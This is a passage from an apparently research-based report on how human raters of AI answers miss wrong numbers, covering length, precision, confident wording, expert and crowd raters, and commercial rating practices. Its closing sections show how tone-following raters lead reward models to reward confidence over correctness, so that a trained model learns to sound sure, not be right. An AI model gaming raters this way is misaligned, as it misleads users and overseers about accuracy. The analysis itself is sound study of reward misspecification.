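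The same round showed that a general impression of an answer can affect how people judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different prompt. Such answers were irrelevant but as accurate as any others, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked more factual errors in these answers. A good impression could well have the opposite effect and make people overlook real errors.

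### Length and polish

For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji planted the errors themselves. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then checked and edited them by hand. The versions were of six kinds. One kind was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor errors, and one had about three major errors. The other two had correct facts but the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50.

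The minor errors were mainly invented names or incorrect numbers, so this is one of the few studies relevant to wrong numbers. In answers about coping with stress, for example, the version with minor errors recommended ten hours of sleep, and the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day.

Two groups of people compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. The first was 377 workers on Mechanical Turk, who could not submit a verdict in the first 20 seconds. The second was 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, who judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs. Wu and Aji call this second group experts, but its members did not have to know the subject of the question.

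The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. If answers A and B have ratings *R*(A) and *R*(B), the expected score of A is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. The crowd's rating was 1025 for long answers with several major errors and 970 for short correct ones. The difference of 55 points gives the long, wrong answer an expected score of 58%. Among the degree holders the ratings were 892 and 1029, and the expected score was 31%. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs.

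| First answer | Second answer | First answer's score, crowd | First answer's score, degree holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | Short, correct | 67% | 68% |
| Long, one minor error | Short, correct | 65% | 65% |
| Long, several major errors | Short, correct | 58% | 31% |
| Long, one minor error | Long, correct | 48% | 46% |
| Long, several major errors | Long, correct | 41% | 17% |
| Long, several major errors | Long, correct, bad grammar | 51% | 22% |

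The degree holders were much better than the crowd at penalising major errors, but had almost no advantage with a single minor error, such as one invented name or one wrong number. When the answers were the same length, one minor error moved the score only 2 points from an even split for the crowd and 4 points for the degree holders. In both groups, a long answer with a minor error scored 65% against a short answer with none.

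Polished language mattered less than length, but crowd raters still scored answers with several major errors about as highly as correct answers with poor grammar. Asking them to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language hardly improved their judgments.

Preferring the longer answer can be reasonable. An answer twice as long usually contains more advice, and raters were asked to pick the better answer, not the more accurate one. The rows that compare answers of equal length are therefore better evidence of how well raters catch errors than the rows that mix lengths.

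Ties also make the percentages harder to interpret, because each tie counts as half a win. A score of 58% could mean 58 wins and 42 losses in 100 comparisons, or 16 wins and 84 ties. The first result would show a real preference for the wrong answer, while the second would mean that raters mostly had no preference. Both groups declared ties more often than the language models that judged the same pairs. The degree holders' figures are also rough because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

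Wu and Aji left out questions on mathematics, programming and rough numerical estimation because judging the answers takes extra effort. The numbers in their study are therefore incidental details in general advice. Raters may be more likely to check a figure when the question is about heating costs than when they read that ten hours of sleep relieves stress, but the study can't show whether they are.

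### Precise figures, equations and citations

Numbers can also seem more credible when they look precise. In a 2014 study by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, volunteers read other people's answers to geography questions and judged how confident those people had been. They judged someone who answered "20.85 miles" more confident than someone who answered "21 miles", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*.

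A second experiment tested whether precision also earned trust. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that 163 paid participants guessed the prices of items in a game and saw suggestions from an audience, such as $60 or $63. They then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, and preferred those who had given more precise figures.

Precision doesn't always help a speaker. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* cites the 2014 result alongside older work suggesting that precision loses its appeal when it seems unwarranted. Two experiments in *Context, precision and social perception* found that the impression a speaker makes by saying "forty-nine minutes" rather than "around fifty minutes" depends on the setting. So a reader may think $93.17 is a better-informed figure for the heater's monthly cost than "about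 $90", but might be suspicious of a forecast of next year's bill to the cent.

None of these experiments used answers from an AI model. The effect could be weaker with AI answers if people expect a computer to produce exact figures. Trusting an exact figure would also be less justified, because a language model can add decimals to a guess, whereas a person who gives a distance to two decimal places has usually measured it or looked it up. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes models that cite the right dataset but give the wrong figure from it, and gives the example of reporting the Philippines' 2024 economic growth as 6% when the official figure was 5.7%.

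Irrelevant mathematics can have a similar effect. For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience reading research reports. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of former prisoners, and scored the quality of each from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence about a mathematical model to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence and its equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and the symbols referred to nothing in the abstract.

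| Field of degree | Participants | Average change in score from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The changes for the first two groups could easily be due to chance. An average gain of 4.7 points is also small compared with the variation between individuals (standard deviation 21). Experience reading research did not protect people, since those who had read more than 100 reports were affected at least as strongly as those who had read 10 to 100. Training in a technical field apparently did protect them, though Eriksson points out that the groups may have differed in other ways.

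Direct replications are hard to find. The closest study is an earlier one that Eriksson cites, in which Weisberg and colleagues (2008) added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with this addition, but neuroscientists did not. Both results suggest that a formula above the heater calculation could raise some raters' opinion of the answer, even if it is the wrong formula. But Eriksson's participants judged quality and did not look for errors, so the experiment doesn't show that an equation makes a wrong number harder to spot.

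Citations may lead readers to trust a number taken from a source, much as an equation leads them to trust a calculated one. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people rated their trust in a language model's answers 0.39 points higher when the answers carried a citation. A random citation lowered the rating by 0.27 points. If the two effects add, an answer with a random citation was still trusted slightly more than one with none. Five citations earned no more trust than one. This pattern would fit readers who notice whether a source is there and give it a quick look, though the study was not about numbers.

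### Raters of newer models

The studies by Hosking and colleagues and by Wu and Aji used models from 2023. More recent studies show that people still respond to confident wording, but the evidence on length is mixed.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested the effect of wording alone. They showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on strongly worded openings 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese, and relied less on hedged ones.

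According to the same paper, people tend to rely on plain statements, which express no level of certainty, even more than on strongly worded ones. Most numbers in AI answers are stated this way, as in "The heater uses 620 kWh". The 65% isn't a miss rate, because the participants were deciding whether to use answers to trivia questions, not rating them.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against a simple preference for length. GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, they slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, with a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choice. The exception was lists, which people liked about as much as reward models did.

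This is compatible with Wu and Aji's result. Their longer answers had room for more advice, while the longer answers in the newer study repeated the same content in more words. The newer study's raters were also better prepared. Most had passed a recruitment platform's test for AI tasks, and they had to justify each choice in writing. They could evidently recognise padding, but the pairs contained no planted errors, so the study doesn't show whether they would have checked a number.

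Raters were somewhat more drawn to style in ordinary preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs of answers that developers had used to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair used lists or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The answers differed in other ways too, so the structured ones may simply have been better.

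Public voting sites have the same problem on a larger scale. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing models, warns that voters may favour longer or more confident answers even when the information is no better, and that some may not read both answers. It does not measure either effect. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes on 116 models from that site and finds that the associations of votes with formatting, length and language overlap heavily. It also notes that adjusting Arena's rankings for length and formatting changed their order, but researchers could not tell whether style was a bias or a genuine sign of quality. Votes alone can't settle this, because nobody has recorded which answers were correct.

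### When relying on cues makes sense

Raters can reasonably rely on cues such as fluency when checking is slow and most answers are right. A crowdworker in Hosking and colleagues' study who spent five extra minutes per pair looking up facts would have earned less than £5 an hour instead of £13. Checking can even make verdicts less accurate. If 5 answers in 100 are wrong, a rater who accepts everything is right 95 times, while one who catches 3 of the errors but wrongly rejects 9 or 10 correct answers is right only 88 or 89 times.

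Some of the cues are informative when they come from people. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people who gave more precise estimates tended to be more confident and more accurate, and that precision carried information beyond their stated confidence. Someone who trusts the adviser who says $63 over the one who says $60 is following a rule that often works.

How well strong wording signals a correct answer depends on the model. In English, the strongly worded answers that Rathi and colleagues collected from GPT-4o were wrong 11% of the time, compared with about 19% for its answers overall, so strong wording was some evidence that an answer was right. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were 36% and 33%, so strong wording was useless as a guide to accuracy. Hedges are no more dependable. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models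 use the same hedging phrase at very different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions. A rater who learned what "probably" means from a model's answers on one subject could badly misread it on another.

People also rely on a model when its answers are easy to check and often wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven short puzzles that have numerical answers and tempt the reader into a mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the reader has to find the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. A single addition is enough to find the mistake, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

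Some participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the tempting wrong answer, with an explanation, to about half the puzzles. Participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time and its right answers 92.7% of the time. The first figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many would have given the tempting answer anyway. It is fairer to compare people with and without the chatbot. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 31.5% of the ones it got wrong. Having the chatbot still raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%.

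Time and motivation explain only part of this. In a second experiment, a 30-second limit made little difference to how often people followed wrong answers (72.3%, against 74.6% without the limit). In a third, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. Participants without pay or feedback rejected 20.0% of the chatbot's wrong answers. Those with both rejected 42.3%, but still followed more than half. All of these people were using the chatbot rather than rating it, so raters may do better.

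A rater who accepts every AI answer finds none of the wrong ones. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to AI is not inherently irrational, and that seems right for a user who wants a correct answer most of the time, but it doesn't justify a rater doing the same. Going by tone is even harder to justify when a rater is choosing between two answers. If one answer about a heater gives 720 kWh and the other gives 620, and the model's tone has nothing to do with which is correct, a rater who picks the more confident answer will choose the wrong number about half the time.

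## What subject knowledge adds to a rater's judgement

A rater who knows how heaters work can judge the heater answer by that knowledge rather than by its tone. For this reason, developers now recruit many of their raters as "experts". But researchers and recruiters use that word for several kinds of people, who would catch different errors.

### Four kinds of expertise

Subject knowledge is knowledge of the answer's topic. For the heater question, that topic is electric heating, which a rater might have learned about on an engineering course or by fitting heaters for a living. Subject knowledge is different from general numeracy, which is ease with percentages, powers of ten and rough estimates. It is also different from training in the rating task, which means knowing the instructions and having practised on examples with known errors. Recruiters often ask for a degree in any subject, which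 shows that someone can study, but this too is different from knowing the answer's topic.

The right answer, as before, is 720 kWh and $108.

| What the rater has | Errors the rater should catch | Errors the rater may well miss |
|---|---|---|
| General numeracy | 620 kWh for 720 kWh; $1.08 for $108 | An out-of-date tariff; the forgotten thermostat |
| Training in the rating task | The same two, and the tariff if the instructions say to look it up | The forgotten thermostat |
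| A degree in any subject | None for certain | Depends on the subject |
| Knowledge of electric heating | 720 kW for 720 kWh; the forgotten thermostat; a bill of absurd size | 620 kWh for 720 kWh |

This sorting is based on the example, not on an experiment. Subject knowledge gives a rater a sense of the right size, which is enough to reject $1.08 for a month's heating. To catch the error in the last row, an electrician still has to do the multiplication, because 620 kWh is only 100 kWh (14%) too low and looks plausible.

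A degree in one subject can help little with hard questions in another. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested people on difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the question's field got 65% right. Equally qualified people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing would have given 25%. The gap is partly by design, because question writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong. Answering a question is also harder than judging an answer with its reasoning laid out. Still, it would be unwise to expect a rater from another field to replace a specialist, even with web search.

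Training in the task can matter more than subject knowledge when the difficulty lies in the instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) sorted texts from 14 political science studies into categories. All three are doctoral students with political science training, but they are not specialists in all 14 topics. On one task, their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.64 after they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. When they asked specialists to label some of the texts from two other studies, they found no sign that the specialists disagreed with them more than the three disagreed among themselves. The study used political texts and measured agreement, not accuracy. For numbers, the equivalent would be a rule on how much rounding to allow,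 or on whether "720 kW" counts as an error when the figure is right.

Paying more does not reliably get raters with either kind of skill. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, needed people to label errors in step-by-step answers from language models. They write that anonymous crowdworkers struggled to do this accurately even at averages "upwards of $30 an hour", so they used five experts instead. They don't say how often the crowdworkers were wrong, so this is a report of their experience, not a measurement. Thomson and Reiter got good work from three crowdworkers for less money, but only after screening applicants with a test that most failed.

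The labels from ROSCOE's experts also show which errors such a rater has to find. The experts found arithmetic errors in 7 of 200 model answers to school mathematics problems, and what the researchers call commonsense errors in 58. Commonsense errors are mistakes about general knowledge that the problem doesn't supply, such as the number of inches in a foot or how to work out a speed. In one example, Jordan has two children who each need five nappy changes a day, and Jordan's wife does half of them. The model works out that there are 2 × 5 = 10 changes and that the wife does 10 ÷ 2 = 5. It then adds 10 + 5 and concludes that Jordan does 15. All three calculations are correct, but the right answer is 5.

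Raters don't need a degree to notice when a solution to a school problem combines correct sums in the wrong way. The experts in ROSCOE were skilled at reading reasoning step by step, and that was enough for such problems. An answer about a drug dose or a pension could contain the same sort of error, but to catch it the rater would need to know how the drug or the pension works.

### One set of summaries, two panels

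Three experts and five crowdworkers scored the 1,600 machine-written news summaries in SummEval, and the two panels barely agreed. Narayanan compared the scores of a language model with 32 billion parameters with each panel's average. The model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts', depending on which of four qualities was being scored, and at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. How well a developer could report that this model agrees with human raters therefore depends on which panel the developer uses.

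Narayanan tried six sizes of the model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while correlation with the crowd never got much above 0.05, so the model's limits don't explain the gap. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random either, since each one's scores predicted the other four's quite well.

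The crowdworkers' scores seem to have depended more on the article than on the system that summarised it. Sixteen systems had each summarised the same 100 articles, so Narayanan could separate the two effects. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more than expected by chance. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, against the 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers tended to give similar scores to all sixteen summaries of an article, whether good or bad. This held even for factual consistency (whether the summary's claims match the article), the quality closest to catching a wrong number, so the crowd's scores were no help in choosing the most accurate system.

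The experts' apparent advantage here may partly reflect differences in how the two panels worked. The experts rated in two rounds, and in the second they could see one another's first scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, on the same kind of scale as before. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores, and reached 0.49, slightly higher than the experts' first-round agreement. SummEval also has no gold label to settle which panel was right. Narayanan says the main danger is that people will misuse the result as evidence of poor crowd work, and points out that these crowdworkers had passed a screening and earned an average of $12 an hour.

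Checking a summary is also very different from checking a calculation, because a rater can compare the summary with an article on the same screen and needs no outside knowledge. SummEval's experts had researched summarisation but were not authorities on the news stories, so any advantage they had came from knowing the task. The panels' ratings don't show whether an electrician would beat a crowdworker on the thermostat.

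### Knowing the field and knowing the question

Even among people with the right degree, some know the subject of a particular question far better than others. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined whether this changes raters' verdicts. They hired five raters, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to judge long, referenced reports that AI systems had written in answer to research questions in computer science. In the "near-expert" setting, four of the raters chose questions in or near their own area from an existing list. In the "deep-expert" setting, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew very well, ideally from their own research.

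The raters compared three reports at a time. They marked irrelevant passages, scored how well each report covered the question, and checked whether the cited sources supported a few central claims. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same reports. The table shows the share of pairs on which the model's verdict matched the human one.

| What the two verdicts were about | Near-experts | Deep experts |
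|---|---|---|
| Which report is better overall | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the question | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether cited sources support the claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Whether each citation is useful | 50.0% | 50.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model judges more like a near-expert than a deep expert, and that deep experts expect more of the evidence behind a claim because they know the literature. Both conclusions are reasonable guesses, but with only 60 pairs in one setting and 75 in the other, even the widest gap in the table could be chance. The two settings also used different questions and a slightly different set of AI systems. The table measures agreement with a model, so a lower figure for deep experts might mean that they caught errors the model missed, or only that they had stronger opinions.

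In a follow-up, the researchers took passages where the model had disagreed with a rater about relevance and showed the rater the model's reasons. Raters in both settings stood by their answers about equally often, in 15% to 17% of cases. Otherwise, near-experts more often switched to the model's answer, while deep experts tended to call the difference a matter of opinion. If the same happens with numbers, raters with partial knowledge of a subject may be the easiest to talk out of a correct objection.

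Raters with subject knowledge still often disagreed. In a larger set of comparisons, on questions assigned at random, two of these raters gave the same verdict only 55% of the time. The figure rises to 83% if a tie from one rater counts as half a match with a preference from the other. Some of the systems were close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely. But the raters also used different criteria, with one giving most weight to citations and another to relevance and coverage. Two experts who spot the same wrong figure in a report can reasonably disagree about how much it matters.

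### Who rates commercial models

Commercial raters have often had to judge answers on subjects far outside their knowledge. In the Bloomberg report *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) interviewed six people who worked for Google through outside companies. They said they had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without any special expertise. Some of these contractors earned as little as $14 an hour, and internal documents set deadlines as short as three minutes per answer. One example in the instructions described evidence a rater could use to judge the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

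The same instructions told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and said they did not need "a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. In a sample answer about Michael Jackson, the model dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The instructions called this verifiably incorrect but minor, given the question. That is reasonable for this answer, but applying the same approach to every answer means that a rater may notice a wrong figure, follow the rules exactly, and give a rating that does not reflect the error.

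Google told Bloomberg that some of the workers might have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy. It also said that the ratings did not directly affect the models' output and that it had many other ways of promoting accuracy.

Until December 2024, contractors who rated Gemini's answers for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Google then changed the guidance to "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge," according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on a TechCrunch report. Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the area. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that they could still skip a prompt only if information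 was completely missing, such as the full prompt or answer, or if harmful content required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the question to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but together help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily affect accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

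That defence depends on how Google uses the ratings. If it records judgements of format and content separately, and ignores the content judgement when a rater has added the note, little harm follows. But if the form ends in a single overall score, a rater who understands only the layout of the two heater answers will favour the one with headings and 620 kWh, and the resulting label will look the same as one from an engineer. Google didn't specify in its reply which of these happens.

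Google was recruiting specialists at the same time. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the Guardian's account of GlobalLogic's two grades, "generalist raters" and "super raters". Workers told the newspaper that the company began with 25 super raters in 2023 and later had almost 2,000. Most of the first recruits were teachers. Others were writers or had master's degrees in fine arts, and some were physicists with doctorates. Smaller groups of super raters had highly specialised knowledge. The super rater checking a physics answer could therefore be an expert in physics or someone with a good degree in another subject.

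*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of about 40,000 preference pairs, in which three to five raters judged each pair. NVIDIA required raters of science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions to have a degree in a relevant subject, and raters of code to have work experience as software engineers. All raters could search the web but could not use a language model.

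| Type of question | Requirement for raters | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| General | No special requirement | 0.896 |
| STEM | Relevant degree | 0.894 |
| Code | Software engineering experience | 0.897 |
| Languages other than English | Fluency | 0.857 |

The raters with relevant degrees agreed no more than the general raters did. The degrees may still have helped, since STEM questions may be harder. The researchers also calculated these figures after keeping only the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart, which would make almost any group look consistent.

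The HelpSteer3 instructions also limited how much the raters' knowledge could matter. Raters had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the collection leaves out many of the questions on which a wrong number would do the most harm. For other questions, raters were to weigh the effect of the mistakes instead of counting them. The instructions give the example of two answers about the winner of the 2024 European football championship, one that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, and another that names England but gets the date and city right. Raters were to prefer the first, which is sensible, but the preference label then marks an answer with a wrong date as the better one.

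By 2026 recruiting specialists had become an industry. Mercor, a company that supplies raters and whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". For much of this work, specialists now write a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of what a good answer must contain, instead of choosing between two answers. This takes hours, and others then review the result. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) also describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

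The match between worker and task can still be loose. The Chinese feature follows a former journalist, whom it calls Katya, after an AI interviewer had questioned her about her CV. Her first project suited her background in writing but ended after a few days. Mercor then offered her another, in which she judged how well a chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right, often in conversations with people who seemed to be practising their English. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists recent graduates with advanced degrees, underemployed writers and corporate staff facing layoffs among those who do this better-paid work. Many will know a subject well, but that helps them catch a wrong number only when the number comes from that subject.

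### Errors that experts miss

Specialists with the right knowledge also miss most of the errors in some kinds of text. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, tested 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. They sent each reviewer three papers, with nine major and five minor errors of method seeded in each. On the first paper, reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. Some reviewers then received training, face to face or from a self-teaching package, but it had little effect. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

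Reviewers probably noticed more errors than they reported, since a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may see no reason to list the rest. But this can't explain why reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than the others. More than 60% of them failed to mention a biased way of assigning participants to groups, which was the error that reviewers caught most often overall.

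These were errors in how a study was set up and, as in the thermostat example, the arithmetic was still correct. We therefore can't infer much from the result about how often experts miss simple miscalculations, but it is worrying for modelling errors, which are the best reason to hire an expert.

The people who write tests for AI models have an even stronger motive to get the answers right, because a wrong answer key penalises models that answer correctly. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote and other specialists reviewed. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicts 29% of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers later had experts review questions in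 the same area and put the rate of disagreement at about 18%.

One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element that might well be a solid. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of it, which lasted about a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse blamed the reviewing rules, under which reviewers did not have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes. Knowing chemistry is of limited use to raters who don't have time to apply it, and the contractors in Alba's report had three minutes.

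School mathematics has fewer wrong answers, as one would expect when anyone can redo the sums. GSM8K, from which ROSCOE took its 200 problems, has a test set of 1,319. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues rechecked the test problems that leading models had failed. They removed 110, mostly because the wording was ambiguous, and corrected the answers to 10. Contractors rather than professors wrote and checked GSM8K, yet under 1% of the test problems needed a corrected answer. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are much harder, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. The comparison does suggest that the difficulty of checking an answer can matter more than the checker's expertise.

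### What an expert's time buys

At $14 an hour, three minutes of a contractor's time costs 70 cents. Hwang and colleagues paid their raters an average of $31 an hour, and an overall comparison of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, so each report cost about $8 to judge. When raters also checked relevance, coverage and citations, a comparison took 90 minutes in total and cost roughly $15 a report. Specialists' rates vary widely. On 4 December 2026, one platform advertised $300 an hour and another $24 for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. At $300 an hour, three minutes costs $15.

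Whether this is worth paying depends on how common the errors are and how many more of them the expert catches. Suppose a share *w* of answers contain a certain kind of error. An expert costs *c*(E) per answer and has a hit rate of *h*(E), while a crowdworker costs *c*(C) and has a hit rate of *h*(C). The price of each additional error caught is then

(*c*(E) − *c*(C)) / (*w* × (*h*(E) − *h*(C))).

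Suppose an expert costs $8 per answer and a crowdworker 70 cents, and 5% of answers contain a modelling error. If the expert catches 60% of these errors and the crowdworker 10%, each additional error the expert catches costs $7.30 / (0.05 × 0.5) = $292. If 20% of answers contain a modelling error, the cost falls to $73. For arithmetic slips, the expert might catch 60% and a crowdworker with a calculator 55%. If 5% of answers contain a slip, each additional one caught would cost $2,920.

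The hit rates here are invented, because none of the studies cited so far measures them for experts and crowdworkers on the same calculations. The closest evidence comes from Wu and Aji, whose degree-holding raters did much better than the crowd on major errors but hardly better on a single minor one. The ratio between the three prices, however, doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Under almost any assumptions, it is a waste to pay a cardiologist to redo a multiplication, but paying one to notice that a dose wasn't adjusted for the patient's kidney function may cost little compared with the harm the error could cause.

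Developers can therefore save most of the money by sending each question to the cheapest person who can judge it. They could sort the questions by subject in advance, or use statistical models to estimate which raters are good at what. The rule that Google dropped in December 2024 did some of this sorting at no extra cost, because raters skipped questions they knew were beyond them. But it would have worked only for questions that look difficult, such as one about a rare heart condition, which most people realise needs a specialist. The heater question looks like a multiplication problem, so a rater who has forgotten the thermostat would see no reason to skip it.

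## What missed errors do to preference data and trained models

Whoever rates the heater answers will miss some wrong numbers, and the developer will then train on labels that mark the wrong answer as better. The harm depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the mistakes are scattered or all favour the same kind of answer.

### From win rates to rewards

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score and that raters pick the better answer more often when the scores are further apart. If answers A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that A wins is

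1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Turned round, the formula converts a win rate *p* into a reward gap:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

An answer that wins half the time has a reward gap of 0, and one that wins 73% of the time has a gap of 1. (Elo ratings use the same formula, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 points.) *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) says the model treats preferences as noisy observations of real differences in quality.

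Random labeling mistakes shrink the reward gap between a correct answer and a wrong one, but the correct answer keeps the higher reward as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Suppose every rater can see that 720 kWh is right and 620 kWh is wrong, but 20% of the labels flip at random because people misread the screen or click the wrong button. The correct answer still wins 80% of the time, and the reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If only 5% of the labels flipped, the gap would be 2.94.

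### When raters follow tone

Suppose instead that a rater checks the numbers with probability *q* and otherwise picks the more confident-sounding answer, here the one that gives 620 kWh. The rater picks the correct answer only when they check, so its win rate is *q* and the gap is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

| Chance that the rater checks | Correct answer wins | Reward gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.39 |
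| 0.6 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 0.2 | 20% | −1.39 |

When raters prefer the correct answer less than half the time, the wrong answer earns the higher reward. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of that reward difference more precise.

The top row matches the result for 20% random flips, so we can't tell from a single pair which kind of error the raters made, but the difference appears across a whole dataset. Suppose the more assured answer is right in half of the pairs and wrong in the other half, and *q* is 0.4. Raters label every pair in the first half correctly and 60% of the second half wrongly, so 30% of all labels are wrong. If the same share of wrong labels were scattered at random, the correct answer would win 70% of the time in every pair, with a gap of 0.85.

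If raters follow tone, a reward model can learn to reward tone itself. Suppose correctness adds *a* to an answer's reward and a confident tone adds *b*, and a further 5% of labels are flipped at random so that no win rate is exactly 100%. When the confident answer is right, it wins 95% of the time, which gives *a* + *b* = 2.94. When it is wrong, the correct answer wins 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 41% of the time, which gives *a* − *b* = −0.36. Solving these gives *a* = 1.29 and *b* = 1.65, so an answer gains more reward by sounding confident than by being right. RLHF then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, and it is probably easier to train a model to sound confident than to multiply correctly.

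### Why a majority vote can make things worse

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that the usual training process relies on the assumption that combining the votes of raters who disagree will recover the true signal. They say this works when the disagreement is mostly random error. For example, if each rater's vote has a 20% chance of being flipped at random, the majority of three independent raters is correct 89.6% of the time by the earlier formula, compared with 80% for one rater.

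When raters follow tone and *q* is 0.4, a single rater is right 40% of the time, a majority of three 35.2%, and a majority of nine 26.7%. Going from one rater to three widens the reward gap in favour of the wrong answer from −0.41 to −0.61. Adding raters makes the majority vote more likely to match what most individuals would choose, so it helps only if most individuals choose correctly.

AI judges don't easily solve the problem of missed errors, because their mistakes overlap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that nine leading AI judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

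### How real raters differ from this model

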